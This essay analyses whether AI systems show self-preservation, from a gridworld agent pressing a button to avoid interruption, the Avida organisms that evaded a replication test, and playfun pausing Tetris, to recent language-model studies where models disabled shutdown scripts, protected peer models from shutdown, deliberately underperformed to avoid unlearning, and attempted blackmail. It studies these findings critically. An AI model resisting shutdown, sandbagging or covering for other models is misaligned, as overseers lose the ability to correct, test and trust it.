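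Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and left out the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as earlier theoretical work had predicted.

The difference comes from how each algorithm learns from an interruption. A2C is "on-policy", meaning it evaluates its behaviour by the actual results, including interruptions. For A2C, the direct route is worth −29 on average and the detour 38.

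Rainbow is "off-policy", which means it estimates how good the best action in each square would be, whatever the agent actually did there. When the agent tries to go left towards the goal from the interruption square, an interruption replaces this with a move up, which leaves the agent where it is. Rainbow records that going up achieved nothing, but does not lower its estimate for going left. In the episodes without an interruption, going left works every time, so the direct route looks worth 42, and pressing the button would only add four steps.

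This result depended on a small change that Leike and colleagues made to their version of Rainbow, so that it recorded the move the agent actually made. If it had recorded the move the agent attempted, the agent would have learned that going left often fails, which would have given it a reason to press the button. Whether an agent resists interruption can therefore depend on which of these moves is recorded.

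A2C's button-pressing is closer to self-preservation than the Tetris pause is. The interruption stops the agent inside its world, and the reward lost through interruptions shaped what it learned. A2C resembles the chess robot that learned its arm movement in practice sessions, because it acquired a response that had earned reward rather than working out a plan on the spot. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. If the agent could still earn its reward there, pressing the button would not earn it any more, and with enough training it should stop taking the detour.

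Accepting an interruption can be just as misleading as resisting one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the same world without explaining what the symbols meant. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden measure of safe performance, close to the 42 points for an uninterrupted direct route. In its written reasoning, it mistook the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect, and when the interruption stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

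### An ending that left nothing to learn from

Branavan's program could press the Shutdown button of the computer it ran on, which really would have stopped the program. According to Benson, who shared an office with him, Branavan left copies of the program practising overnight in virtual machines, simulated computers running inside a real one. Some mornings he found the real computer switched off, with no record of a crash. One day he saw the mouse pointer on the only monitor not showing a virtual machine move to the Start menu, click Shutdown and confirm it.

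Benson imagines the program estimating that opening the printer folder was worth 20 points and copying a file was worth 10. In this example, the estimate for Shutdown remains a question mark because shutting down ended the program before it could record a result. Branavan solved the problem by adding a line of code that stopped the program from confirming a shutdown.

This story is an office-mate's recollection, written up for a hacker magazine, and its scores are only an illustration. *Reading Between the Lines*, an MIT paper about a similar learner, supports the general set-up but not the story itself. That learner operated Windows 2000 inside a virtual machine because the researchers needed to reset Windows to a chosen starting state. With this reset, a shutdown inside the virtual machine would not necessarily stop the learning. In Benson's story, the shutdown stopped everything because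 it happened on the real computer.

If the story is accurate, the program did nothing to avoid shutdown because shutdown never affected what it learned. Selection could still have removed the habit of pressing Shutdown, as with the chess robots that their makers scrapped. If Branavan had run many slightly different copies on separate computers and each morning had copied only those still running, the ones that tended to press Shutdown would have disappeared.

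### What halting preserved in Avida

The halting behaviour spread through the Avida population in much the same way. The claim of self-preservation is stronger here than for Tetris in one respect, because Ofria's system deleted organisms that failed the test. The behaviour also suited the circumstances, since the same code stopped copying itself in the test but copied itself quickly in the population.

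But no organism weighed these consequences. A simple check on the input numbers would have been enough to get past the filter, and it did not need to represent the test or deletion. Without the genomes, this remains an inference, but nothing in either first-hand account suggests that the organisms did anything more elaborate.

Selection favoured both survival and replication directly in the Avida organisms. Code that remained in the population and copied itself became common, and this would have happened whether or not the organisms had goals. Surviving the test could be described as a means to the goal of copying, but the organisms did not choose to survive in order to copy themselves.

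It is also not obvious whether halting preserved the individual organism, its genotype (the exact list of instructions in its genome) or its lineage (the line of descent it belonged to).

Halting made an organism no safer than its ordinary ancestors. A mutant that had never acquired the task would also have passed the test, because it was no faster than its parent. Halting protected an organism only from the danger created by its ability to perform the task. This explains why the organisms that halted outlasted those that performed the task during the test. But the organisms that halted displaced the ordinary ones because they copied themselves faster.

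The organisms that performed tasks part of the time are even harder to describe as preserving themselves. An organism trying to stay in existence would have done better never to perform the task. Yet in the earlier calculations, organisms with only a 10 percent chance of passing the test left the most descendants on average. Those calculations assumed that unmutated offspring did not have to take the test. If that is right, selection favours a habit even though the test deletes most of the new mutants that have it.

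The genotype is a slightly better candidate, because passing the test let an organism make many copies of its genome. But each mutation produced a new genotype that had to pass its own test. A lineage could last through these changes, keeping both the rewarded task and the code that hid it from the test.

Something preserves itself only if its own actions keep it going. In Avida, the organisms' actions preserved their lineage, which is a series of organisms and carries out no instructions itself.

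Ofria's switch to random inputs shows that the adaptation took place across the population, not within individual organisms. The population's second way past the filter might look like a system finding new means after somebody blocked the first, but an organism that halted only on the old test numbers could not change its method. If it received different numbers and performed its task, it failed. The part-time organisms spread because mutations had given them different code.

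Kenton and colleagues' analysis of the thermostat also fits Avida. An Avida organism on its own fails their test of agency, but an organism together with the evolution that produced it may pass, because a different filter led to different organisms. That larger system was not protecting itself either, because Ofria's filter removed individual mutants and never threatened to shut down the evolving population.

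Evolution can also produce organisms that behave in ways that lead to their own deaths. Zimmer describes the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, which hunts in swarms. When a swarm runs out of prey, its members gather into a stalk. Those at the top turn into spores that wind or water can carry elsewhere, and those that form the stalk die. Similar behaviour in the Avida organisms would have resembled a system giving up its existence for a goal, but it would not have shown that they had one. We could determine whether they had a goal only from how the behaviour came about.

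### In what sense halting was "for" survival

Biologists often say what a trait is for without meaning that anyone intended it. A trait's function, on the selected-effect account, is whatever effect caused selection to favour it in the past. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product.

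By this account, the function of halting was to get past Ofria's filter. The first organism to halt on the test numbers did so because of a chance mutation, and its halting had no function yet. Halting acquired its function as descendants inherited it from ancestors that had passed the test because they halted.

On this account, the behaviour's function was to keep an organism's measured speed down, which was all it needed to pass. Skipping the task would also have done this. The complete stop that inspired the phrase "playing dead" may have been a by-product, like the noise of the heart. Lehman and colleagues give the anecdote the heading "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test", which is closer than "playing dead" to what the filter required.

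An opossum may play dead by going limp when a predator threatens it, and a predator sometimes loses interest in prey that does not move. If opossums inherited this response from ancestors that it helped to save, then the function of going limp is to survive attacks, whether or not an opossum understands what it is doing. Lehman and colleagues make this comparison when they say that the test presented the organisms with "what amounted to a predator".

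The comparison with an opossum holds for the function of the behaviour but not for its details. Going limp protects the same animal that was in danger, and the opossum may do it again in the next attack. An Avida mutant took Ofria's original test once, probably on separate virtual hardware, and kept its place in the population because of the result.

Halting was "for" survival in the sense that later Avida organisms halted because halting had helped their ancestors survive, whether or not any of them wanted to survive.

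### Ofria's remark as shorthand

Ofria was using shorthand when he told Zimmer that the organisms "said, 'Let's play dead'". The best defence of this shorthand is Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. The stance is justified if the predictions turn out well, even for something as simple as a chess program.

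The stance would have helped predict what happened in Avida. Someone who thought of the organisms as trying to get round the filter would have expected more trouble after Ofria randomised the test inputs, even though the trouble might have seemed to be over if they were thought of only as code that responded to certain inputs.

However, the prediction depends on who is supposed to want what. If each organism wanted to stay alive, it should have stopped performing the task altogether under random inputs. The organisms that spread took a gamble instead, which makes sense if a lineage "wants" as many descendants as possible. The best way to predict what a single organism will do is to look at its code, which halts on some numbers and carries on with others. Ofria's shorthand therefore suits a population over many generations better than it suits the organisms he described as talking.

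The stance gives a similar result for playfun. Treating the program as if it wanted higher numbers in memory helps explain the pause, Mario's jump into the pit and Pac-Man's death among the ghosts. If playfun had wanted its characters to survive, the jump and Pac-Man's death would make no sense.

### Whether selection can be dangerous without goals

Someone might still argue that whether a system has a goal makes no difference to safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AIs can act as though they intend to spread themselves even if they don't. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat them both. The fluke can do this without a plan or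 any ill will towards the ant.

Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to decide whether natural selection applies. They are close to Dennett's, except that later versions only have to resemble earlier ones, not copy them. Avida meets all three, and commercial AI systems could too, because companies build on their previous systems and imitate successful rivals. Hendrycks points out that a system might spread by only seeming useful. Users' impressions would then be an imperfect test, like Ofria's measurement, and companies would keep the systems that did well on it.

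His argument is mainly about which AI systems people copy and use, but training can also favour a harmful tendency that nobody intended. A2C learned to press the button because doing so had brought more reward, and it did not need to fear interruption to learn this. A larger machine that learned to disable its off switch in the same way could be dangerous.

The reply is right about the danger. Ofria's organisms got around a rule meant to control them without having any goals. The microbiologist Richard Lenski told Zimmer that Avida's organisms could not survive outside it, because they exist only in its computer language. But Ofria thought that harmful computer viruses would one day evolve as his organisms had, and said that "it's going to be scary". A virus that evolved to get past security software could do serious damage without having any goals.

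Selection for survival is not the same as instrumental self-preservation, and the difference affects how people should respond. A habit produced by selection depends on the conditions that favoured it, so when Ofria changed the test numbers, organisms that relied on the old ones lost their advantage. A system that understood it was being tested and planned around that might cope with new numbers the first time it saw them. But selection can also produce organisms that exploit gaps in a test that nobody has noticed, and it will keep doing so as long as getting past the test brings an advantage, as it did until Ofria tracked replication directly.

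Hendrycks uses both ideas. In his fictional account of how AI might develop, many systems come to protect themselves "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function". This is the instrumental argument, which applies only if the systems' behaviour is sensitive to that fact. His argument from selection doesn't require this sensitivity.

But selection does not always favour systems that resist being switched off. It favours whatever spreads, and in Avida the part-time organisms could spread even though many of them were deleted. Similarly, if users preferred an AI product that shuts down whenever they ask, companies would make more copies of it and fewer of a rival that resisted. To predict whether selection will produce resistance to shutdown, one has to know what makes people keep and copy a system.

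## How retellings differ from the original accounts

Two collections made stories like these easy to cite in the spring of 2018. Lehman and colleagues posted the first version of their anecdotes, including Ofria's, in March. On 2 April, Victoria Krakovna announced a public list of cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her list came to include both playfun and Avida, and several later versions of the Tetris story use its wording or something very close.

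Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* gathered cases that were scattered across older lists and asked readers to send in more. One commenter valued such cases as a "proof of concept" when explaining safety problems, and another praised the list "insofar as it's accurate". The list is mostly accurate about the Tetris and Avida cases, but its short entries leave out some details that affect how readers interpret the stories.

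### The two entries in Krakovna's list

A copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has about 60 entries, most with a short description and a link to the original source. The Tetris entry's full description is "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing", and it links to Murphy's paper.

The list uses the phrase "to avoid losing" loosely, though readers may take it to mean that the program was protecting itself. In the entry for the game *Road Runner*, an agent "kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2". Playfun appears in two other entries. In one, it deliberately dies in *Bubble Bobble* to reach the place where the character reappears. In the other, it is about to lose a hockey game and exploits a bug that makes an opposing player vanish, which forces a draw. Together, the three playfun entries show a program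 that did whatever its measure favoured, including dying, but a reader could not tell this from the Tetris entry alone.

The list's entry on a similar case is more careful. Researchers bred programs to play a strategy game, and several of the programs developed ways to crash it. According to the entry, programs were more likely to be "killed" if they lost, so crashing the game gave them an advantage in selection. That explains the behaviour without a motive. An equally full entry for Tetris would have had to mention the counters in memory, but Murphy offered that explanation only for *Bubble Bobble*. The phrase "to avoid losing" does at least describe what the pause did.

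The Avida entry, "Playing dumb", follows Muehlhauser's April 2021 summary almost word for word and credits him, so the wording probably dates from after his post. It describes the fixed inputs, the switch to random ones and the organisms that performed tasks part of the time, and ends with replication still speeding up. Muehlhauser's summary ends there too, but below it he printed the full passage from Lehman and colleagues, which includes Ofria's successful fix. Because the entry leaves out the fix, readers may think the organisms beat every test that Ofria could devise.

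The entry also cites the 2001 paper on mutation rates as the original source. The filter probably belonged to a different experiment, so readers who follow the link are unlikely to find the story there.

### How the Tetris story changed

By November 2018 the Tetris line had appeared in *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post that also describes Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories and resists any attempt to divert it from its goal. The post uses Tetris only to show that such programs took a far easier path to their goals than people expected. The pause supports that point, but beside the paperclip story it can look like a small example of the same resistance.

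The video game site Kotaku, which seems to have told the story in the same year, wrote that the AI paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". The word "itself" implies that the program is what loses, although playfun carried on after every loss. Boing Boing compared the systems in Krakovna's list to mischievous genies and called their tricks "cheats".

The humour site Cracked treated the pause in *Tetris* as surrender, writing that the program "concluded that the best move was to simply pause the game and give up". But its version keeps more of the mechanism than the others do. It explains that the program looked for the variables that a game treats as progress and tried to raise them, and that it dropped blocks without regard to where they landed. Another writer took the same pause for a refusal to lose, so the pause alone is poor evidence of a motive.

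The most misleading version is a row in a table on the wiki page *Reward Hacking*. It lists the Tetris program as an "RL game" (reinforcement learning) and gives the intended goal as "Survive as long as possible". That was not Murphy's goal, and if it had been, pausing would have achieved it and would not count as reward hacking.

Course materials could explain how the reinforcement learning label gets attached. Slides from the University of Illinois define reward hacking as something that an AI trained by reinforcement learning may do, give "specification gaming" as another name for it, and refer students to an "entertaining list" in an online spreadsheet. Krakovna's list is also a spreadsheet, and it includes evolved programs and search as well as reinforcement learners. Her announcement mentioned both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, but a student who opened the list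 after reading the slides' definition could reasonably assume that everything in it had learned from rewards.

### Avida as a treacherous turn

The Avida story reached Muehlhauser through Carl Shulman, who noticed it in a Chinese social media post and then found that it had already appeared in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Muehlhauser called it a "treacherous turn". He explained in a footnote that this means a system learns to detect when someone is monitoring it, hides its unwanted properties during monitoring, and shows them at other times.

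Apart from the word "learns", this retelling accurately describes the organisms that halted on the fixed inputs, and it doesn't require them to have had a plan. It is wrong about the organisms that performed tasks part of the time, because they couldn't detect the test.

Someone who shared Muehlhauser's post on a forum went further, introducing it as an example of how "mesa-optimizers" might escape training by "realizing they're being tested". A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself searches for ways to meet some objective, but the Avida organisms didn't search for anything.

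### Avida as deception

In *AI Deception* (August 2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed systems that had "learned how to deceive". They defined deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The definition requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to mislead people and results from optimising for such an outcome. They deliberately did not require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

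Avida loosely fits this definition. Ofria's automatic filter had no beliefs, so the false belief was his own expectation that replication rates would stay level. The organisms' behavior misled him about how well the filter worked, but he soon saw replication rates rising in the population.

The survey divides its cases into general-purpose systems, such as language models, and "special-use systems designed with reinforcement learning". It puts Avida in the second group, with programs that feint in the war game *StarCraft II* and bluff at poker. Park and colleagues wrote that they focused "mainly" on reinforcement learners in this group, and they mentioned that Avida's environment was evolutionary. But they also wrote that Lehman and colleagues "trained AI agents" in it. Nobody had trained the organisms, and the experiment was Ofria's; Lehman and colleagues had collected an anecdote about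 it.

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" lists the case under "cheating the safety test", a name taken from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly when they detected an emissions test and at other times emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Leike and colleagues had made the same comparison with their own test world in 2017. The behaviour is similar, but its origin is very different. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the test was for and programmed the cars to pass it, whereas the Avida trick arose through mutation and selection without anyone intending it.

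The same heading appears again in the survey's discussion of risks, where it refers to future AI systems that may become capable of "strategically deceiving" their safety tests. The shared heading makes Avida look like an early case of strategy. Park and colleagues could have added a caveat that they give in the next subsection, about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its ball. They explain there that the deception came from the structure of the training environment and not from any strategic awareness, which is also true of Avida.

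Despite these discrepancies, Ofria's organisms are a good example of what they wanted to warn about, which is that a system can pass a test without having the property the test is supposed to check. A passage in the journal version, published in *Patterns* in May 2024, describes the experiment more accurately, as simulated evolution. But it adds a new discrepancy by saying that the organisms reproduced slowly during the test, whereas Lehman and colleagues say they appeared not to replicate at all.

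### The newspapers and the critics

Hannah Devlin covered the survey for *The Guardian*, according to MIT News. In the text FinTech Weekly reposted, she wrote that "AI organisms" in a digital simulator played dead "in order to trick a test" meant to eliminate fast replicators. Her wording is closer to the original than the survey's because it restores the word "organisms" and leaves out "safety", but "in order to trick" still suggests a purpose.

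Other outlets put more emphasis on intent. The news site Futurism opened a report of 7 June 2024 by claiming that AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". *AI deception?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected that both the article and the papers behind it attributed intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. This criticism is only partly fair to Park and colleagues, who explained why their definition avoids beliefs and goals and returned to the question in an appendix. But they also called Meta's *Diplomacy*-playing program an "expert liar" that engaged in "premeditated deception", and readers will remember those words more easily than a definition.

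Academics disagreed on the same point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, which collected comments for journalists on the day the journal version came out. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh said that AI systems "have no concept of deceiving or any intention to do so". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought that Park and colleagues had been careful not to claim that they do. Rovatsos also said that bluffing is within the rules of poker, so a program that bluffs is playing the game. None of the comments discussed Avida, and this defence doesn't extend to Ofria's organisms, because they defeated the purpose of his rule, which was to keep replication rates level.

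Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, classify the case better. They list Volkswagen as an example of deception that people introduced, and Avida as an example of deception that arose unintentionally, "possibly even without the AI in question being strategic". In a footnote, they compare such cases to weeds that have evolved to look like a crop. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, so the ones that resemble the crop survive, even though weeds can't reason about deception.

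The comparison with weeds suits Avida better than the one with Volkswagen. Farmers' weeding selects for weeds that escape it, just as Ofria's filter selected for organisms that got past it, and neither the weeds nor the organisms need to understand this. Kovařík and colleagues' short summary of the experiment is less reliable. They credit the experiment to the 2001 paper and say that the organisms replicated fast in all "except the test episodes", which leaves out the organisms that got past the filter after Ofria randomised the inputs.

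### How often anyone calls it self-preservation

None of these retellings uses the words "self-preservation", "survival instinct" or "shutdown" for either story. Kovařík and colleagues use "self-preservation", but about a language model, Claude 4 Opus. Others may well have applied such words to playfun or Avida, since both stories also circulate in talks and conversation. In print, writers usually describe the Tetris case as gaming or cheating and the Avida case as deception or cheating.

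The clearest exception is *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a 2023 article for general readers in The Conversation that shares authors with the deception survey. It attributes the Avida agents' behaviour to "a goal to survive, rather than a goal to deceive". The article makes the reasonable point that deceptive behaviour doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it does so by replacing one goal with another, although its authors' own definition of deception had not required any goal. Selection accounts for the halting without either goal.

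### The claims against the record

The table compares the commonest phrases with what Murphy, Ofria and Lehman and colleagues reported.

| Phrase | Does the original account support it? | What it may lead a reader to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI learned" (both stories) | Partly. Playfun learned its measure from a recording but found the pause by searching. In Avida, a population evolved. | The system worked out the trick from its own experience. |
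| "Reinforcement learning" (both stories) | No, not in the usual sense. | Training punished the system for losing, or for failing a test, until it stopped doing so. |
| "Indefinitely" (Tetris) | Nearly. Playfun didn't unpause in the one run that Murphy reported, but he didn't say how long that was. | The program had decided never to resume. |
| "To avoid losing" (Tetris) | Yes, as a description of the effect. The scoring had no separate penalty for a loss. | The program's aim was not to lose. |
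| "Safety test" (Avida) | No. Ofria was holding replication rates level for a study of mutations. | Somebody was checking whether a dangerous AI was fit for release. |
| "AI agents played dead" (Avida) | Partly. Organisms did stop replicating in the test, but the later ones got past it without halting. | Individual AIs knew about the test and pretended. |

Some of these phrases come from the original accounts. "Play dead" is Ofria's own, and the heading that Lehman and colleagues gave his story begins with "Learning". People who work on evolved programs often use "learn" to mean change over generations, but a newspaper reader has no reason to know that.

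The word "agent" has a similar problem. In computer science it can mean almost any program that acts in an environment, so Park and colleagues could fairly apply it to a digital organism. But many people now take "AI agent" to mean a language model that reads email and writes software, which has very little in common with an Avida organism.

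## What the stories count for as evidence about present AI models

Even an accurate retelling of the Tetris pause or the Avida experiment may be weak evidence about AI models. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A wet pavement, for example, is poor evidence that somebody washed it, because rain also wets pavements.

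### How far the pause should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule turns this principle into arithmetic. The odds of a hypothesis are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and an observation changes them as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a reader hears about the Tetris pause without knowing how playfun worked. She starts by giving a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that the program acts to keep itself running. (The numbers here are invented.) She guesses there is a 60 percent chance that such a program would pause before losing, and a 2 percent chance that any other program would. The pause is then 30 times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so her odds rise to 30 to 9, which is a 77 percent chance.

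Then she learns how playfun chose its moves, and that the game's counters probably kept rising during a pause. Any score-maximizing search built like this might pause when the alternative was losing the game, so she raises the chance of a pause without self-preservation from 2 percent to 50. The ratio falls to 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and her odds become 1.2 to 9, or just under 12 percent, which is barely above where she started.

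Nobody has measured how often such a search would pause, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If it were 30 percent instead of 50, she would end up at 18 percent. She can also read playfun's code, which shows that the scoring took no account of whether playfun was running, so she doesn't need the pause as evidence about playfun itself.

The pause is even weaker evidence about language models. Playfun would have paused in 2013 whether or not today's models resist shutdown, so the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is close to 1. The pause is relevant to language models only if it supports a general claim that covers both kinds of system, such as that programs searching hard for a high score tend to find unplanned ways to avoid whatever lowers it. The pause is fair evidence for that claim, but the claim applies to a language model's shutdown only if shutdown affects something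 that works like a score, which it may or may not do.

### Stories that people chose for their surprise

The Avida story reached most readers through a collection that set out to gather surprises. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, which Lehman and colleagues describe as a "greatest hits" collection. It is good evidence that such surprises happen, since the people involved supplied the accounts, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did roughly what the researcher wanted. The same 90 submissions could have come from 1,000 experiments, with surprises in 9 percent of them, or from a million, with surprises in about one in 11,000.

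Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of the anecdotes highlights "how common and widespread" such results are. "Widespread" seems fair, since the stories represent the work of more than 50 researchers, but showing that such results are common would also require counting the experiments in which nothing unusual happened.

The likelihoods also depend on which results people retell. If 200 independent experiments each have a 1 percent chance of producing, by accident, something that looks like self-preservation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If people then retell only the most lifelike result, their story is very weak evidence about whether any of the 200 programs had a motive.

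Neither old story has a reported rate or a control condition, meaning a comparison in which the supposed cause is absent. START turned up so often in other games that Murphy considered it a problem, so the timing of the famous Tetris pause could be partly luck. Counting how often playfun paused with low and high stacks over a few dozen runs would help show whether the pauses were related to the danger of losing. For Avida, the obvious comparison is with populations that took Ofria's test with random inputs from the start.

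*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same weakness misled researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers noted down the most impressive signs without asking how often such a pair would occur by chance. Excitement about the research collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

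Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, find similar problems in research on language models. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told him it was blind. They less often mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. A story about a modern model can therefore be just as weak as evidence as one about playfun. The better experiments are stronger evidence because researchers ran them many times and varied the conditions.

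### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known of these experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the design. Palisade gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to receive the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

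The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. This does not surprise Thorstad, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He finds the effect of further instructions more interesting. When the user's prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the prompt explained that they should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance to 2 percent.

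Thorstad thinks this study supports the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that it supports much more, because it is a single study of one task with no serious harm at stake, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance. However, that was true only when the prompt included an instruction about shutdown. Without that instruction, three of the 13 models resisted nearly every time.

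### Ambiguous instructions or a reason to keep running?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built their own version of the test. The model had to request maths questions until none were left and then submit all its answers. On its third request, it received a warning that the next one would shut it down, which would stop it from submitting anything. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was that request. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each row.

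| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| The warning arrives partway through the task | 7% |
| As above, but the instructions mention in advance that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The instructions put shutdown above everything else and tell the model to keep requesting questions | 100% |
| As above, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
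| Original instructions, with the shutdown request arriving after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 93 percent in the first row includes many attempts by Gemini to submit early or save its results, so it is not the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. Palisade's measure would have counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

The third and fourth sets of instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, across 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and the result applies only to that wording in that environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their instructions would work elsewhere. They concluded that the models' sensitivity to wording made the test too noisy to reveal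 a drive for self-preservation, though a mild one remained possible.

Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of its failures to comply under the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of failures when the instructions mentioned shutdown in advance. A model that treats the warning as the real puzzle may disable a script in an attempt to do what the user wants.

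Palisade agrees with more of this than the headlines might suggest. In an interview introduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, its director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a true survival drive. In *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research says current training methods produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore less interruptible. Palisade and the DeepMind team still disagree about how much of the behaviour unclear prompts explain. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, but when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts.

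Both sides doubt that the models value survival for its own sake. But a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems still shows instrumental self-preservation. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar objection, arguing that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with their goal but give more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, clearer instructions change the outcome without showing that this reasoning was absent.

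One of the investigators answered by distinguishing narrow from general self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down would stop the task in its instructions. In the general kind, training has inclined the model to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The distinction is useful because a user can remove a goal that came from a prompt by rewriting the prompt, but a general inclination might remain. The commenter was not persuaded, because a model could rediscover the value of staying on with each new task.

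The narrow explanation seems to fit the maths test best, with the puzzle explanation accounting for some of the runs. If so, these experiments give some evidence of instrumental self-preservation in language models and very little evidence of anything like an instinct.

### Other tests reported in 2026

Kahn (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind published research that March on earlier findings of blackmail and similar efforts to avoid shutdown. Google DeepMind traced these findings largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. The risk of such behavior fell to almost nothing without that emphasis, which real business prompts almost never contained.

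Kahn writes mainly about a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, whose prompts did not stress the goal either. The researchers gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if carried out faithfully. All seven sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a friendly history. The presence of another model also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials with a peer present and 1 percent without one.

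A model that saves another model is not preserving itself, so resistance to shutdown can evidently have a cause other than self-preservation. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. Possible causes include role-playing, patterns copied from training data, safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve the other model.

Researchers usually choose between such explanations by changing the prompt. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, studied a test in which the model DeepSeek R1 read that scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead to "unlearning", the removal of some of its abilities. It deliberately scored low in about 60 percent of runs. Its reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score, because the prompt also said the aim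 was to see whether the model could be deployed. Two different rewrites of the materials reduced the figure to 6.5 and 4.2 percent, close to the rate of ordinary error.

Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion explained the low scores. But in one rewrite they labelled the passage about consequences as information for developers that models should ignore. That could have cleared up a misunderstanding, or made a model that cared about deployment pay less attention to the threat. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends such changes as the most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. The same caution applies to the DeepMind instructions, which both clarified the user's priorities and gave the model a stronger order.

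Failure rates from these tests also need careful interpretation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for failures, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven. The researchers warn that they deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored details to the models they were testing. They add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so a rate measured in 2025 may not describe a model released a year later.

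### What the experiments can ask that the stories cannot

Language-model experiments have a great advantage over the old stories because a researcher can change a single condition and run the test again. The third of the five questions about apparent self-preservation, whether the behaviour stops when shutdown would not harm the goal, has the clearest answer. When the shutdown request came after the maths was finished, all three models in the DeepMind study complied every time. A model that protected itself only to finish its task would do this, but so would one that followed its instructions in order. The result is therefore stronger evidence against survival as an end in itself than for survival as a means of finishing the task.

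The results with the clarified instructions partly answer the fourth question, whether a system accepts being shut down when that serves the goal. Shutdown was now the user's top priority, and the model had to run the command that would shut it down, but it was told this explicitly. A stricter test would give a model a task it could complete only by ending its own run, and leave it to work that out.

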